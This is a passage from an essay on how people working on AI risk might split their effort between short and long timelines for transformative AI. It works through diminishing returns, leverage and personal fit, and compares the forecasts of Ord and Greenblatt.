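The usual reason to divide people between sprinting and investing is diminishing returns. The first ten people to prepare for an early date may do the most obvious and urgent work, while the thousandth person preparing for a later one may add little. Suppose each doubling of the work done in time for a given date is worth the same amount (logarithmic returns). With the student's payoffs and even odds of short timelines, the best division of a hundred people is then 52 sprinting and 48 investing. At a 10% chance of short timelines, about 10 should sprint, and at 80%, about 83. The best number of sprinters rises steadily with the probability, whereas with constant returns it jumps from none to all at 91%.

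Logarithmic returns also give a simple rule for dividing effort between dates. If *n* people work towards a date with probability *P* and leverage *L*, one more person adds about *P* × *L*/*n*. The best division makes *n* proportional to *P* × *L*, because moving a person from one date to another would then gain nothing.

Todd's split of 70%, 15% and 15%, from the comments on *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, was for short, medium and long timelines that were equally likely. The rule therefore implies that work has about 4.7 times (70/15) as much leverage under short timelines as under medium or long ones. Todd noted that some people would still build long-term career capital in this scenario, but fewer than normal.

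The leverage ratio of 4.7 depends on how quickly returns diminish. If a group had to quadruple its work to double the benefit, the same split would imply a ratio of only 2.2. If each doubling of the work halved the remaining harm, the ratio would be 22. With logarithmic returns and Levin's multiplier of 3, the best split would be 60%, 20% and 20%. In their Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor argue that longer timelines give people more time to improve their strategic understanding. If that and other advantages of later work cancelled the extra leverage, the split would be equal thirds.

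Logarithmic returns also come close to assuming the answer, because they make it infinitely bad to have nobody working towards a possible date, so some people must always prepare for each one. But others are already at work, and a hundred newcomers to a field of thousands would hardly change the returns on either path. The constant-returns answer may be nearly right for those newcomers, unless one date is badly neglected.

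### Later years can only serve the later date

The case for starting with the early date is stronger because people can move to the later date if the early one passes. Suppose that in 2023 a planner had 500 people and thought transformative AI equally likely to arrive in 2033 or 2043. If it doesn't arrive by 2033, all 500 people will spend the next ten years preparing for 2043. Splitting them evenly in 2023 would therefore give the later date much more work in total than the early one.

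| Effort before 2033 | Person-years for 2033 | Person-years for 2043, if AI has not come by 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Half on each date | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| All on 2033 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The planner therefore has to have everyone work on the early date for the first ten years just to give the two dates equal effort. With logarithmic returns and equal leverage, this is also the best plan. If 2033 had only a 30% chance, it should still get 60% of the effort in the first decade.

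The example assumes that all work for 2043 can wait until 2033, but some has to start earlier. Somebody who needs a doctorate and ten years of experience by 2043 has to begin before 2033, and so does anyone building a movement that grows a little every year. But the number of people working on AI risk will probably grow, which strengthens the case for leaving the later date to later recruits. Money is easier to move between dates than labour, since a funder can save this year's budget for 2040.

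### The group's plan or one's own fit

Even a group that knew the ideal division of work would have to decide who should do what. The reader who objected to the title of Lawsen's post wanted the community to estimate how many of its members should do PhDs. Lawsen thought they disagreed mainly about this method. Lawsen believed that deciding first what fraction of a community should do each kind of work is usually a poor way to allocate talent, but gave no argument for this.

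Ignoring fit would sacrifice a lot of impact. Suppose the student has a classmate who would achieve 4 units by sprinting under short timelines and 2 under medium ones, but whose training would be worth only 10 units under medium timelines. One of them should sprint and the other should invest. If the student sprints, the pair achieves 5 units under short timelines or 12 under medium ones. If the classmate sprints, they achieve 4 or 52. A plan that only specified one person on each path would allow either assignment, despite this difference.

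But if people choose by fit alone, they may all prepare for the same timeline. If every student in a group is slightly better suited to a doctorate, they will all enrol, and all be too late if timelines are short. The reader's suggestion of a higher bar deals with this, because as timelines shorten, those who would gain least from a PhD leave first. This works without anyone assigning places, as long as each person has a rough idea of what the others are doing and can judge how much one more person would add. Buchak describes a similar case, in which a risk-avoidant donor who knows that everyone else is giving to one charity should give to the other, as a way of hedging "our" bet.

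It is hard to tell whether the AI safety field is neglecting short or long timelines. In his Forethought essay, Ord urges governments, academics and civil society to hedge more against AI arriving early. But he suspects that the field itself already focuses too much on early arrival, since he sees far more appeals for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. He thinks the field probably underrates projects that take five years or more. Greenblatt replied that most people, or at least most of the available talent, should focus on short timelines. Giving weight to other experts widens his forecast somewhat, but he doesn't think that changes much.

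Another reply to Ord was that the right balance between short and long timelines varies by kind of work. Many people research problems other than alignment as though they had decades, and their reports rarely explain how to solve those problems if AI comes soon. A field could therefore focus too much of its technical work on the next two years and too little of its other work on the same period.

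Much of the disagreement between Ord and Greenblatt could come from their forecasts. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, while Greenblatt gives about 50% to a somewhat different milestone, the full automation of AI research. With logarithmic returns and three times the leverage for work aimed at those five years, the field should devote 43% of its effort to that period under Ord's forecast and 75% under Greenblatt's. If the true share today is 60%, Ord is right, given his forecast, that the field leans too far towards short timelines, and Greenblatt is right, given his, that it should lean further. If the share is 90% or 20%, they should agree on which way to move. A survey asking people in the field which dates their work is for could estimate the current share.
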